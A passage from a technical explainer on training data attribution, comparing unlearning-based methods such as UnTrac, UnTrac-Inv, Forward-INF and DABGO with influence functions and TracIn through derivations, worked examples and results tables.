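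Plain ascent avoids this work, but after starting from the finished model, it uses no information about the remaining data. From θ = 1, ascent on A follows the same path whether the loss on B is shallow or steep. Adam doesn't supply this information, because UnTrac runs it on text from the dataset being unlearned. Kingma and Ba relate Adam's average of squared gradients to the Fisher information, a measure of curvature, but Adam divides by the square root of this average. *How Far is Adam from Natural Gradient Descent?* (2026) tested whether Adam behaves like a method that uses the full Fisher information and concluded that it is closer to sign gradient descent.

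Influence functions can also be understood as a form of unlearning that limits how much the model changes. According to earlier work described in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), influence functions in neural networks estimate a model that has a higher loss on the removed example but stays close to the finished model in its parameters and predictions. UnTrac also raises the loss, but does nothing to keep the model close to the finished one.

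### How long the predictions hold

Retraining a neural network often gives different results from those that influence functions predict. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, examined five assumptions that might explain this:

1. The loss is convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped, so each weighting of the data has a single best model. This is false for neural networks, but they prove that influence functions don't need it. If the Hessian is invertible, a small change in the weights leaves a stationary point (a place where the gradient is zero) close to the old one.
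2. The Hessian is safe to invert. In practice, most of its curvatures are close to zero, which makes the result unstable. Arnoldi iteration avoids the problem by ignoring the flat directions.
3. The path of training doesn't matter. Influence functions predict the nearby stationary point, but a new training run may end somewhere else.
4. The effects of training steps simply add up. TracIn assumes this, and it leaves out a term that Schioppa and colleagues derive.
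5. A small change in a text's weight produces a proportionally small change in the final parameters. This becomes less accurate as training continues, and they found no way around it.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) addresses the first assumption in another way. It treats training as a random process that could produce many different models, and examines how removing data changes the distribution of those models.

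The term missing from TracIn concerns how early steps affect later ones. Let Δₜ be the rate at which the parameters at step t change as the weight of Z increases. For plain gradient descent over T steps,

Δ_T = −Σₜ ηₜ ∇L(Z; θₜ) − Σₜ ηₜ Hₜ Δₜ

where Hₜ is the Hessian at step t and both sums run over the steps before T. TracIn includes only the first sum. The second is there because an early change moves the model to a different place, where all the later gradients are different too. Suppose that one example shifts a parameter, and that training continues with a learning rate of 0.1 where the curvature is 2. Each later step multiplies the shift by 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8, so only 11% of it remains after ten steps, but TracIn still counts all of it. Where the curvature is −2, each step multiplies the shift by 1.2, and after ten steps it is about six times as large.

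Schioppa and colleagues proved that the gap between two training runs with slightly different weights can grow exponentially with the sum of the learning rates. They measured the gap in BERT, a language model they fine-tuned to classify film reviews, and in ResNet, an image classifier. The runs used the same batches in the same order, so only the weights differed. The gap grew exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly.

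To see what this does to predictions, Schioppa and colleagues took a saved model, slightly reduced the weight of one training example, and continued training. They did this for 32 training examples and compared the changes in loss on 16 test examples with the influence scores. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps but soon fell and fluctuated around zero. For ResNet, it started lower and declined steadily. They conclude that influence functions predict the effect of a short period of fine-tuning and shouldn't be judged by how well they predict retraining.

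The short-term predictions can still be useful. For each misclassified film review, they found the 50 training examples that most supported the wrong answer, changed their labels to the right answer for that review, and fine-tuned on them for up to 50 steps. This fixed far more errors than doing the same with random examples whose label matched the model's wrong answer. For ResNet, the improvement was only about 2%.

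Schioppa and colleagues also adjusted TracIn's gradients for Adam, the optimizer used to train BERT, which made the predictions worse. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, had more success by following the effects of AdamW, a common variant of Adam, through every later step. They left one example out of one training step, replayed the rest of the run, and compared the actual and predicted effects. For GPT-2 at a learning rate of 0.00001, the Spearman correlation was 0.48 when the formula assumed plain gradient descent and 0.84 when it accounted for AdamW. For Llama 3.2-1B at its lowest learning rate, it rose from 0.33 to 0.67. The improved predictions were still less accurate at higher learning rates and when more training followed the omitted example, which fits the earlier finding.

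UnTrac partly avoids this problem because it recomputes the gradient at every step and measures the actual change in loss instead of extrapolating from the finished model. Isonuma and Titov present it as a direct measurement of an effect that influence functions only approximate. But the fine-tuning that Schioppa and colleagues studied continues to use all the training data, with one example's weight changed, while UnTrac trains only on the dataset it is unlearning. UnTrac therefore directly measures a different effect, which isn't necessarily the effect of retraining.

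### Contribution and sensitivity

Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* that the right question depends on whether the investigator can rerun the training or has only the finished model. If they can rerun the training, they can ask about contribution, which is how much a piece of data affected the model through training. With only the finished model, they can instead ask about sensitivity, which is how much that model would now respond to the presence or absence of the data.

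To measure sensitivity, Wei and colleagues continue training the finished model twice, once on the full dataset and once without one example, and compare the test losses. The run on the full dataset is necessary because most neural networks haven't fully converged, so more training would change their predictions even if no data were missing. The order of the batches also affects the result, so they average over 100 random orders. In the main experiments, they replace the run on the full dataset with the average of the runs that each leave out one example, which gives less noisy results.

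Wei and colleagues tested eight methods on four tabular datasets, an image dataset, and the film reviews, leaving out 50 or 100 training examples one at a time. They compared each method's scores with those from further training, using cosine similarity. GradDot was among the best methods at first, but its agreement with further training declined as that training went on. GradCos behaved similarly but was generally worse. They point out that GradDot follows from a first-order approximation to further training, whereas their theory gives no reason to divide by the gradients' lengths, as GradCos does.

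Agreement declined less over time for methods that made fuller use of curvature, and for some it improved, but it never reached GradDot's best level. Agreement was much lower for images and text than for tabular data. Averaging over more random orders improved agreement, and most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20. These experiments removed single examples, and Wei and colleagues leave groups of examples to future work.

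Further training is closely related to gradient ascent. To leave out an example Z, Wei and colleagues subtract a small multiple of its loss from the loss on every batch, so the model descends on the training data as a whole while ascending slightly on Z. If two runs start from θ₀ and one takes a step on all the data while the other takes the same step without Z, their parameters differ by η∇L(Z; θ₀), which is exactly one step of ascent on Z. After that step, further training and gradient ascent diverge, because the updates in further training also depend on the remaining data.

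In the original one-parameter example, further training without A means descending on B from θ = 1. Further training on both datasets would leave θ where it is, so no adjustment is necessary. With a step size of 0.1, the results are:

| Steps | θ after ascent on A | Score of A | θ after further training on B | Score of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | +0.105 | 1.10 | +0.105 |
| 3 | 1.33 | +0.386 | 1.27 | +0.308 |
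| 7 | 1.95 | +1.40 | 1.52 | +0.658 |
| 20 | 6.73 | +22.1 | 1.88 | +1.26 |
| No limit | Grows forever | Grows forever | Approaches 2 | Approaches +1.5 |

Further training approaches the result of retraining here because the loss has a single minimum. Wei and colleagues note that further training and retraining are equivalent for any strictly convex loss, so the questions of contribution and sensitivity then have the same answer, although the answers can differ for neural networks.

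UnTrac measures sensitivity, since it starts from the finished model and measures how updates change the test loss. This differs slightly from the sensitivity that Wei and colleagues define, because it leaves out the training on the remaining data. Isonuma and Titov use the result to estimate contribution, so they check it against retraining.

UnTrac may give a high score to data the model never saw. Suppose a developer trained a model on one copy of Wikipedia and then runs UnTrac on a newer copy. The newer copy contributed nothing to the model because it wasn't used in training. But ascent on it would probably raise the test loss by about as much as ascent on the original, since most of the text is the same. Pruthi and colleagues similarly note that TracIn's formula can score an example from outside the training set, even though that example had no effect on training. A high score therefore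 can't show that a dataset was part of the training data, and a developer has to establish that from other records.

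## Can the output be unlearned instead of each dataset?

UnTrac needs a separate run of gradient ascent for every training dataset, so scoring thousands of individual documents would take thousands of runs. Isonuma and Titov therefore propose a reversed form, UnTrac-Inv, which unlearns the test text once and then measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting each training dataset.

### The reversed procedure

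For the eight corpora and the toxic sentences, UnTrac-Inv works as follows:

1. Compute the finished model's loss on a sample of text from each corpus.
2. Make a copy of the model and update it by a few steps of gradient ascent on the toxic sentences.
3. Compute the copy's loss on the same samples. A corpus's score is this loss minus the loss from step 1.

As a formula, the score is

score′(Z) = Σᵢ [L(zᵢ; θ′) − L(zᵢ; θ₀)]

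where θ′ is the copy's parameters after unlearning. The sum grows with the number of batches, so a fair comparison needs samples of equal size.

Like UnTrac, the method relies on the model using the same parameters for the toxic sentences and the training text. If ascent on the toxic sentences raises the loss on BookCorpus more than on Wikipedia, BookCorpus gets the higher score.

Isonuma and Titov unlearn all 256 test examples as a single batch in five steps, with Adam and the same learning rate as before. UnTrac takes 10,000 steps for each corpus.

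### When the two directions agree

Let g_Z and g_T be the gradients of the loss on Z and on the test text at θ₀, and let H_Z and H_T be the corresponding Hessians. After one step of plain ascent with learning rate η, the changes in loss are approximately

- UnTrac (ascent on Z, change in test loss): η g_T · g_Z + ½η² g_Z · H_T g_Z
- UnTrac-Inv (ascent on the test text, change in loss on Z): η g_Z · g_T + ½η² g_T · H_Z g_T

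The first terms are equal because a dot product doesn't depend on which of its two lists comes first. The second terms differ because each uses the curvature of the loss its method measures. Dividing the learning rate by 10 divides the first terms by 10 and the second terms by 100, so the two methods agree when the step is small enough.

With more steps, both scores are still roughly sums of dot products between the two gradients. But UnTrac computes these gradients during ascent on Z, and UnTrac-Inv during ascent on the test text. The further the two copies move apart, the less reason there is to expect the sums to match.

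The version of the one-parameter example with a steeper loss on B shows how quickly this can happen. The loss on B is 3(θ − 2)²/2, the losses on A and on the test text are both θ²/2, and training gives θ = 1.5. The gradient is −1.5 on B and 1.5 on the test text, so with a step size of 0.1 the first-order score of B is −0.225 in both directions. The actual scores are:

| Ascent steps | θ after unlearning B | Score of B (UnTrac) | θ after unlearning the test text | Score of B (UnTrac-Inv) |
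|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | −0.21 | 1.65 | −0.19 |
| 3 | 0.90 | −0.72 | 2.00 | −0.37 |
| 5 | 0.14 | −1.11 | 2.42 | −0.12 |
| 6 | −0.41 | −1.04 | 2.66 | +0.27 |

Retraining without B gives B a score of −1.125. Unlearning B comes very close to this after five steps, but UnTrac-Inv, which unlearns the test text, never does. Its score for B can't be lower than −0.375, because the loss on B starts at 0.375 and can't fall below zero. Ascent on the test text moves θ towards 2, where B's loss is lowest, and then past it.

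The ranking holds for longer. Dataset A has the same loss as the test text, so both methods give it the same score. After five steps that score is +1.79, and A ranks above B. From the twelfth step of unlearning the test text, however, B ranks above A, because B's steeper loss rises faster once θ is far from 2.

With Adam, UnTrac and UnTrac-Inv can disagree even on the first step. Adam's first step uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so UnTrac's score is roughly g_T · sign(g_Z) and UnTrac-Inv's is roughly g_Z · sign(g_T), each multiplied by the learning rate. For the gradients used earlier, (3, 4) on the dataset and (5, −4) on the test text, the first product is 5 − 4 = 1 and the second is 3 − 4 = −1. Isonuma and Titov's derivation assumes plain gradient ascent, so it doesn't guarantee that the scores agree under Adam, which they used.

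They conclude from the derivation that UnTrac-Inv should work best with few steps and large batches. Their experiments on the toxic sentences fit this. With all the test examples in one batch, agreement with retraining improved over the first several steps and then slowly declined. UnTrac showed no such decline. With one example per batch, UnTrac-Inv's agreement was poor throughout. This may be partly because a single pass over 256 examples then takes 256 steps. Adam's steps have similar lengths whatever the batch size, so the copy can move much further from the finished model before it has used every example.

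UnTrac-Inv also worked with Adam and with Adafactor, a similar optimiser that needs less memory, but failed with RMSProp, although UnTrac worked with it. Isonuma and Titov suspect that averaging gradients over recent steps, which RMSProp doesn't do, has a similar effect to using a larger batch. But the batch already contained every test example, so this seems unlikely to explain the difference. RMSProp's much longer first steps might also explain the failure, though with Adam, UnTrac-Inv's estimates still correlated positively with retraining results when the unlearning rate was ten times the usual one.

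### Where the cost goes

On the 125-million-parameter model, UnTrac-Inv takes about 30 minutes to unlearn a test set, while UnTrac takes four hours to unlearn each corpus. For eight corpora, UnTrac therefore takes about 64 times as long, not counting the time needed to measure the losses. UnTrac-Inv still has to run the unlearned copy on every training text it scores.

Measuring a loss takes only a forward pass, in which the model computes its predictions. Gradient ascent also needs a backward pass to compute the gradient. As a rule of thumb, the forward pass takes about a third of the computation of both passes. Running the copy on 10,000 sequences from each of eight corpora therefore takes about a third of the computation of unlearning them with UnTrac. In practice, the reduction in time is even greater, because the forward passes can use large batches.

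The better choice depends on whether the developer has more datasets or more test texts. UnTrac's unlearned copies can be reused for any number of test texts, whereas UnTrac-Inv needs a new run for each test text but can then score any number of datasets. A developer with eight corpora and thousands of generated answers to explain might still prefer UnTrac, while UnTrac-Inv is the obvious choice for scoring the influence of millions of documents on one answer.

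### The mirrored influence hypothesis

The first-order argument covers small updates to a finished model, but attribution is about what happens when a model trains on different data. Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis*, asked whether a similar symmetry holds there. They compare two quantities:

- the change in loss on the test data when training leaves out a group of training data
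- the change in loss on that group when training adds the test data

They hypothesize that the two are correlated across groups. They subtract the losses in the opposite order from UnTrac, so helpful data gets a negative score, but this doesn't affect the correlations.

Ko and colleagues first used logistic regression on three collections of small images. Training this model is deterministic and has a single best solution, so they could measure the effect of one training image on one test image. Averaged over ten high-loss test images, the Pearson correlation between the two quantities was 0.998 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.994 for Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and 0.967 for CIFAR-10. The Spearman correlations were lower, between 0.73 and 0.90, which they attribute to many images having almost identical scores.

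For a small convolutional network, a type of neural network for images, randomness in training hides the effect of a single image. Ko and colleagues therefore measured the effects of 30 groups of training images on a set of test images. They mislabeled half of the training images and spread them unevenly across the groups, so the share of wrong labels ranged from 0% in one group to 100% in another. The Pearson correlations were 0.96, 0.98 and 0.86 for the three collections.

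This design makes the hypothesis easier to confirm. A group full of wrong labels harms predictions on correctly labelled test images, and adding those test images makes the model worse at predicting the wrong labels. Both quantities may therefore mostly reflect the share of wrong labels. When only 20% of the training images had wrong labels, the correlation for CIFAR-10 fell to 0.75. Eight text corpora without deliberate errors probably differ from one another much less than these groups do.

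### Symmetry in influence functions

Ko and colleagues also prove that influence functions give the same answer in both directions. For removing Z, the formula from the previous section is ∇L(test text; θ₀) · H⁻¹∇L(Z; θ₀). Estimating the effect of adding the test text, by giving it a small weight in training and measuring the loss on Z, leads to the same formula with the two gradients swapped. Swapping them changes nothing if H⁻¹ is symmetric, meaning that its entry for parameters 1 and 2 equals its entry for parameters 2 and 1. The Hessian is symmetric because the order of differentiation doesn't matter, and the inverse of a symmetric table is also symmetric. TracIn also gives the same answer in both directions because it is a sum of dot products.

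The proof applies only to the approximations, so the true effects can differ. In the one-parameter example with a steeper B, adding the test text to the training data moves θ from 1.5 to 1.2. The loss on A falls by 0.405 and the loss on B rises by 0.585.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Influence when training leaves out the dataset | +0.875 | −1.125 |
| Mirrored influence when training adds the test text | +0.405 | −0.585 |
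| Influence function, in either direction | +0.563 | −0.563 |

The signs match and A ranks first in both directions, but the mirrored values are about half as large. Ko and colleagues say existing theory doesn't adequately describe the removal of whole groups, and leave a formal justification of the hypothesis to future work.

### Forward-INF

Retraining with the test data added would take as long as any other retraining, so Ko and colleagues update the trained model on the test data for a few steps and compare the loss on each piece of training data before and after. This algorithm, Forward-INF, is essentially UnTrac-Inv with plain gradient ascent.

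The hypothesis is about adding the test data, which would call for descent, but Ko and colleagues use ascent. They reason that a trained model already predicts typical test data well, so the gradient is small and descent would barely change the losses. Ascent makes the model worse at predicting the test data and data like it, which produces larger differences to compare. The first step has the same length in both directions, so the advantage can only come from later steps, as the gradient grows under ascent and shrinks under descent. In their experiments, ascent and descent performed about equally well.

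Ascent was also tested on the small convolutional networks as a replacement for retraining with the test data added. Two steps of ascent gave scores whose Pearson correlations with the retraining results were between 0.986 and 0.995 with 500 test images, and between 0.905 and 0.970 with 50. These networks were trained on only about 1,000 images.

Ko and colleagues tested a larger network, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with test images that were also in the training data. For each test image, a method should rank its duplicate first. Forward-INF did so every time and took 0.3 minutes per test image. Influence functions did so at most 45% of the time and TracIn at most 6%, and both took at least ten minutes. A method should at least be able to find an exact copy, but this is much easier than ranking different texts that each contributed a little.

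The language-model test of Forward-INF used mT5, a multilingual model, fine-tuned on sentences stating facts. For each test query, each method had to search 15,000 candidate training sentences for ones that state the same fact. The measure was mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 for a correct sentence in first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. Forward-INF scored 0.210 and TracIn 0.166. With 20,000 candidates, the scores were 0.193 and 0.153.

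Both methods had limited time for each query, and Forward-INF examined about 1,300 training sentences per minute, compared with about 300 for TracIn. Ko and colleagues say that TracIn lost because it couldn't examine enough sentences in the time allowed. The result supports Forward-INF as a faster way to search, but it doesn't establish which method would be more accurate with unlimited time. On paraphrased sentences, Forward-INF's lead in mean reciprocal rank shrank to 0.203 versus 0.187, and the methods were almost equal in precision, the share of retrieved sentences that were correct.

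The test also counts a training text that states a fact as having taught the model that fact. The model might have learned it mainly from other text, or before fine-tuning.

### Unlearning generated images and music

Unlearning the output is especially useful for image generators, because people usually want to know which of many thousands of training images led to one generated image. In *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024) tried plain gradient ascent on the generated image, but removing the training images it selected and retraining had no more effect than removing images at random. They got much better results by weighting each update with the Fisher information, which estimates how strongly the training loss depends on each parameter.

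They start from an objective that raises the loss on the generated image while keeping the loss on the training data low:

−L(output; θ) + Σ L(training example; θ)

Computing the sum at every step would take too long, so they approximate it with a quadratic penalty for moving away from the finished model:

−L(output; θ) + (N/2)(θ − θ₀) · F(θ − θ₀)

Here N is the number of training examples and F is the Fisher information, which replaces the Hessian. The approximation assumes that training has brought the gradient of the training loss close to zero. Setting the gradient of the whole expression to zero gives

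θ = θ₀ + (1/N) F⁻¹∇L(output; θ)

In practice, F holds one number for each parameter, the average of its squared gradient over the training data. If the gradient on the output is (3, 4) and F is (1, 100), the update points along (3, 0.04). The second parameter barely moves because changing it would damage the model's other predictions the most. Adam's rescaling doesn't protect those predictions because it uses only the text being unlearned.

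Wang and colleagues apply the update θ ← θ + (α/N)F⁻¹∇L(output; θ), where α controls the step size. It adds each step to the current parameters instead of to θ₀. This makes no difference for a single step, but from the second step on, nothing pulls the model back towards θ₀, as the penalty was meant to do. The Fisher information still directs the updates away from sensitive parameters, but it doesn't limit how far they go.

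To test the method, Wang and colleagues removed the 500, 1,000 or 4,000 images it scored highest from a training set of 118,287, retrained the model, and measured its loss on the generated image. They repeated this for 110 generated images. Removing 4,000 images raised the loss by 0.0098, compared with 0.0035 for random removal and 0.0096 for D-TRAK, a method based on influence functions. The difference from D-TRAK is within the margin of error, and removing the images D-TRAK chose changed the pixels of the regenerated images more.

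Choi, Koo and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning*, applied the same weighting to a model trained on 115,000 tracks. They had no retraining results, so they chose their settings by unlearning 40 training tracks, one at a time, and checking whether the loss rose most on the unlearned track. At first, the unlearned track ranked about 6,600th on average. The program had padded short tracks with silence, so the model was mostly unlearning silence. Once they excluded the padding from the unlearning step, the unlearned track ranked first every time.

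That check confirms that unlearning a track affects the same track most, but it provides little evidence about how well the method ranks different tracks. The single unlearning step took about 20 minutes on one H100 GPU. The forward passes to measure the losses on all the training tracks took about five hours on eight, or about 120 times as much GPU time.

*Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* reports much weaker results for both earlier ways of unlearning an image. Its own method, MUCS, applies gradient ascent to the generated image while training on the original data, and stops when the model predicts that image about as badly as an untrained model would. MUCS then scores each training image by the relative change in its loss.

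The evaluation removed the top 2% of training images for each of 20 generated images, retrained the model without any of them, and generated the 20 images again from the same random starting noise. It then compared how much the images changed with how much they changed after random removal. A result of 0.5 means the method did no better than chance, and 1 means its removals always had the larger effect. The table averages over four measures of image similarity.

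| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 (paintings) | MS-COCO (captioned photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-INF | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| DAS, an influence-function method | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| MUCS | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Wang and colleagues' method thus came close to chance on MS-COCO, although it had matched or beaten every other method there by their loss measure. The two experiments used different models and image sizes, and the later one tuned the earlier methods only on CIFAR-10. The results may therefore disagree because unlearning the output is sensitive to its settings, which would be a serious problem for anyone who can't retrain to choose them.

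A diffusion model's loss depends on random noise added to the image, and the largest improvement in MUCS came from using the same noise to measure the loss before and after unlearning. Using different noise lowered the results by 19%. This improvement wouldn't carry over to language models, because their loss on a fixed text has no such randomness. The relative score and the stopping rule could carry over, but they contributed only about 6% and 4%.

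### Unlearning a generated text

UnTrac-Inv scores whole corpora, but the same unlearned copy can score single passages, since each passage has its own loss. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, do this for text that a language model has generated. Their method, DABGO, makes two copies of the model. It applies ten steps of gradient ascent on the generated text to one and ten steps of descent to the other, both with the Fisher-weighted update. The score of a training passage is the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies:

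score(passage) = |L(passage; after descent) − L(passage; after ascent)|

Berdoz and colleagues suggest that ascent and descent capture complementary information, because generated texts differ in how likely they are under the training data. Combining them also helps mathematically, because two steps of equal length in opposite directions have nearly the same curvature effect on the passage's loss, and subtracting one loss from the other mostly cancels it. In the one-parameter example, one step in each direction on the test text gives losses on B of 0.184 and 0.634. Half the difference is −0.225, exactly the first-order score. After five steps, half the difference is −0.80, which is much closer to the retraining result of −1.125 than the −0.12 from ascent alone.

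The absolute value, however, removes the sign, so the ranking shows how strongly each passage is connected to the output but not whether the passage made it more or less likely. In the example, the scores after five steps are 2.53 for A and 1.60 for B, even though B made the test text less likely. A developer looking for the source of a false statement could therefore find passages that contradict it near the top of the list.

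#### The tail-patch measure

Berdoz and colleagues trained two models with the GPT-2 architecture, one on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and the other on 2 million tokens of books from Project Gutenberg. To evaluate a ranking, they trained the finished model on its top k passages for a single step and measured how much the probability of the generated text changed, as a percentage of its original value. They called this the tail-patch absolute score. The baselines were BM25, which ranks passages by the words they share with the output, Gecko, which compares numerical representations of meaning, and TrackStar, which compares gradients.

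| Method | Wikipedia, k = 1 | Wikipedia, k = 3 | Wikipedia, k = 20 | Gutenberg, k = 1 | Gutenberg, k = 7 | Gutenberg, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 1.6 | 4.3 | 8.9 | 42.9 | 45.3 | 42.8 |
| BM25 | 159.1 | 90.8 | 68.3 | 75.7 | 110.2 | 104.4 |
| TrackStar | 3.9 | 6.3 | 10.3 | 61.7 | 51.4 | 60.6 |
| Gecko | 43.5 | 55.6 | 14.5 | 127.5 | 291.4 | 258.5 |
| DABGO | 133.8 | 101.2 | 76.7 | 98.3 | 235.6 | 470.7 |

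On Wikipedia, DABGO scored highest for every k except 1, where BM25 scored highest. On Gutenberg, Gecko led for k = 1, 3 and 7, and DABGO led for the other values, by a wide margin at the larger ones. TrackStar did little better than random passages on Wikipedia, though Berdoz and colleagues ran it without its query-specific correction.

Given the prompt "Ancient Rome.", the model generated a sentence about a civilisation "centered on the city of Rome". The top passage DABGO retrieved contained that exact phrase. BM25 retrieved a passage on Roman culture, and TrackStar retrieved a list of rulers in the British Isles. For a generated battle scene, DABGO and Gecko both retrieved passages from the novel the prompt came from.

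The tail-patch measure is an imperfect test of influence. It measures how the finished model responds to more training on a passage, which is closer to the model's sensitivity to the passage than to the passage's contribution to the model. Like DABGO's score, it also ignores whether the probability rises or falls, which puts methods that keep the sign at a disadvantage. A probability can't fall by more than 100%, so averages above 100% must include some large increases, but smaller scores could come from changes in either direction. On Gutenberg, even random passages changed the probability by more than 40%.

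In an ablation on Wikipedia with k = 3, descent alone scored 22.5, ascent alone 83.4, and the two together 101.2. Ascent alone was slightly worse than BM25, which doesn't use the model. Berdoz and colleagues' formulas for the one-directional versions contain no absolute value, so part of DABGO's advantage over them may come from ignoring the sign rather than from combining the two directions.

In a small retraining check on four generated texts from the Gutenberg model, they also removed each method's top 20, 50 or 100 passages, at most 0.6% of the training set, and trained a new model from scratch. The average loss on the generated texts was higher after removing DABGO's passages than after removing those chosen by BM25, TrackStar or Gecko. This is better evidence of influence than the tail-patch scores, but four texts are too few to show how reliably DABGO would outperform the other methods.

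UnTrac-Inv can use a small sample from each corpus, but DABGO has to score every passage. For each generated text, it runs both copies of the model over the entire training set, which Berdoz and colleagues consider impractical for models trained on hundreds of billions of tokens. It also scores each passage separately, so it can't detect groups of passages that matter only in combination.

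## How closely do the estimates match retraining?

Isonuma and Titov compared UnTrac and UnTrac-Inv with retraining on small synthetic tasks, using a 3-billion-parameter model, and on the eight pretraining corpora, using a 125-million-parameter model. Both methods agreed closely with retraining on the synthetic tasks. They agreed moderately with it on the corpora, though usually better than older methods did.

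### Separating the task from the answer format

Unlearning can raise the loss on a test question for reasons unrelated to what the training data taught. Suppose one of a model's training tasks is to count the letters in a word and answer in digits. Gradient ascent on this task makes the correct digits less likely, and the model may stop answering in digits. Its loss then rises on every question with a numerical answer. A model retrained without the letter-counting task would still learn to answer in digits from its other tasks, so unlearning would overstate the influence of letter counting.

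Isonuma and Titov tested for this problem with two sets of tasks. In set A, the test questions ask which number comes after a given number, with answers in digits. The four training tasks ask for either the next number or the length of a word, with answers in either digits or words. In set B, the test questions ask which letter remains in a string after removing the others. Two of the training tasks are similar, except that in one the remaining character is a digit. The other two ask for a word's part of speech, answered with the letter or digit that labels the right option.

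T5-XL trained for one pass over all four tasks, which have 256 examples each, in 512 steps of two examples. The tables show each method's scores rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The last column is the Pearson correlation with retraining, which can be calculated from the other four columns.

Set A:

| Method | Next number, digits | Next number, words | Word length, digits | Word length, words | Correlation |
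|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 1.26 | 0.69 | −1.06 | −0.89 | |
| UnTrac | 1.44 | 0.34 | −0.57 | −1.21 | 0.94 |
| UnTrac-Inv | 0.98 | 1.01 | −1.10 | −0.89 | 0.98 |
| GradDot | 0.50 | 0.93 | −1.68 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| GradCos | 0.99 | 0.57 | −1.64 | 0.07 | 0.83 |
| TracIn | 0.09 | 1.58 | −1.08 | −0.58 | 0.72 |
| Influence function (Arnoldi) | 1.06 | 0.57 | −0.03 | −1.60 | 0.80 |
| Influence function (LiSSA) | 0.16 | −1.67 | 0.66 | 0.86 | −0.61 |

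Set B:

| Method | Remaining letter | Remaining digit | Part of speech, letter | Part of speech, digit | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 1.15 | 0.84 | −1.03 | −0.96 | |
| UnTrac | 1.49 | 0.18 | −0.41 | −1.25 | 0.87 |
| UnTrac-Inv | 1.06 | 0.91 | −0.72 | −1.25 | 0.98 |
| GradDot | −0.56 | 1.73 | −0.66 | −0.51 | 0.49 |
| GradCos | 1.20 | 0.71 | −1.31 | −0.60 | 0.97 |
| TracIn | −0.17 | 1.64 | −1.06 | −0.40 | 0.66 |
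| Influence function (Arnoldi) | 1.37 | 0.02 | 0.07 | −1.46 | 0.73 |
| Influence function (LiSSA) | −0.60 | 1.71 | −0.79 | −0.32 | 0.46 |

UnTrac and UnTrac-Inv both score the two related tasks above the two unrelated ones, as retraining does. This is a fairly easy test. A person could read the questions, give every related task +1 and every unrelated task −1, and get correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. TracIn and GradCos also separate the related tasks from the unrelated ones in both sets, and GradCos ranks all four tasks in the same order as retraining both times.

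UnTrac exaggerates the effect of answer format. In set A, the two tasks with answers in digits score 0.20 higher on average than the two with answers in words under retraining, but 0.87 higher under UnTrac. In set B, the differences are 0.13 and 1.08. UnTrac's scores still differ more between related and unrelated tasks than between formats. UnTrac-Inv is much less affected by format, with differences of −0.12 in set A and 0.34 in set B. Isonuma and Titov conclude that neither method seems overly affected by the format, but their scores support this better for UnTrac-Inv than for UnTrac.

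Misleading formats also cause errors in other attribution methods. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on fictitious facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value. The model could have learned each fact only from the documents that stated it. They then added distractors, which were phrased like the test questions but described irrelevant functions. TRAK, a method based on compressed gradients, found about 90% of the right documents when each fact appeared in only one document and there were no distractors, but almost none when distractors were added.

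Yu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the factor 1 − p in the gradient, which lets other tokens outweigh an informative token that the model already predicts with near certainty. They removed the factor by replacing the loss −log p with −log[p/(1 − p)], and they scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens. In one setting with distractors and 50 documents per fact, these changes together raised GradDot's share of correct documents from 1% to 100%. They didn't test unlearning, but UnTrac's first step uses the same gradient as GradDot. As ascent makes the informative tokens less likely, 1 − p grows and those tokens contribute more, which might be one reason UnTrac does better after many steps.

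A similar problem arises when developers look for toxic training data. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations and tested whether attribution methods could find them. The methods did substantially worse when the harmless data included safe refusals of toxic requests, which resemble the unsafe examples in style.

### The pretraining corpora

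For the second experiment, Isonuma and Titov trained OPT-125M, a small, openly available language model, on the eight corpora, once with 40,000 sequences from each and once with the unequal sizes given earlier. Besides the toxic sentences in ToxiGen, they used two test sets. WinoBias contains sentences that refer to people by occupation and gendered pronoun, and TruthfulQA contains questions paired with false answers.

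The table shows Pearson correlations with retraining, averaged over four runs that each used a different sample of 10,000 sequences per corpus.

| Method | ToxiGen, equal sizes | WinoBias, equal sizes | TruthfulQA, equal sizes | ToxiGen, unequal sizes | WinoBias, unequal sizes | TruthfulQA, unequal sizes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnTrac | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
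| UnTrac-Inv | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| GradDot | −0.12 | 0.42 | 0.16 | −0.25 | 0.45 | −0.52 | 0.02 |
| GradCos | −0.05 | 0.52 | 0.45 | −0.34 | 0.50 | −0.40 | 0.11 |
| TracIn | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.59 | −0.19 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Influence function (Arnoldi) | −0.07 | 0.56 | 0.25 | −0.34 | 0.58 | −0.36 | 0.10 |
| Influence function (LiSSA) | −0.04 | 0.39 | −0.18 | 0.07 | −0.09 | −0.10 | 0.01 |

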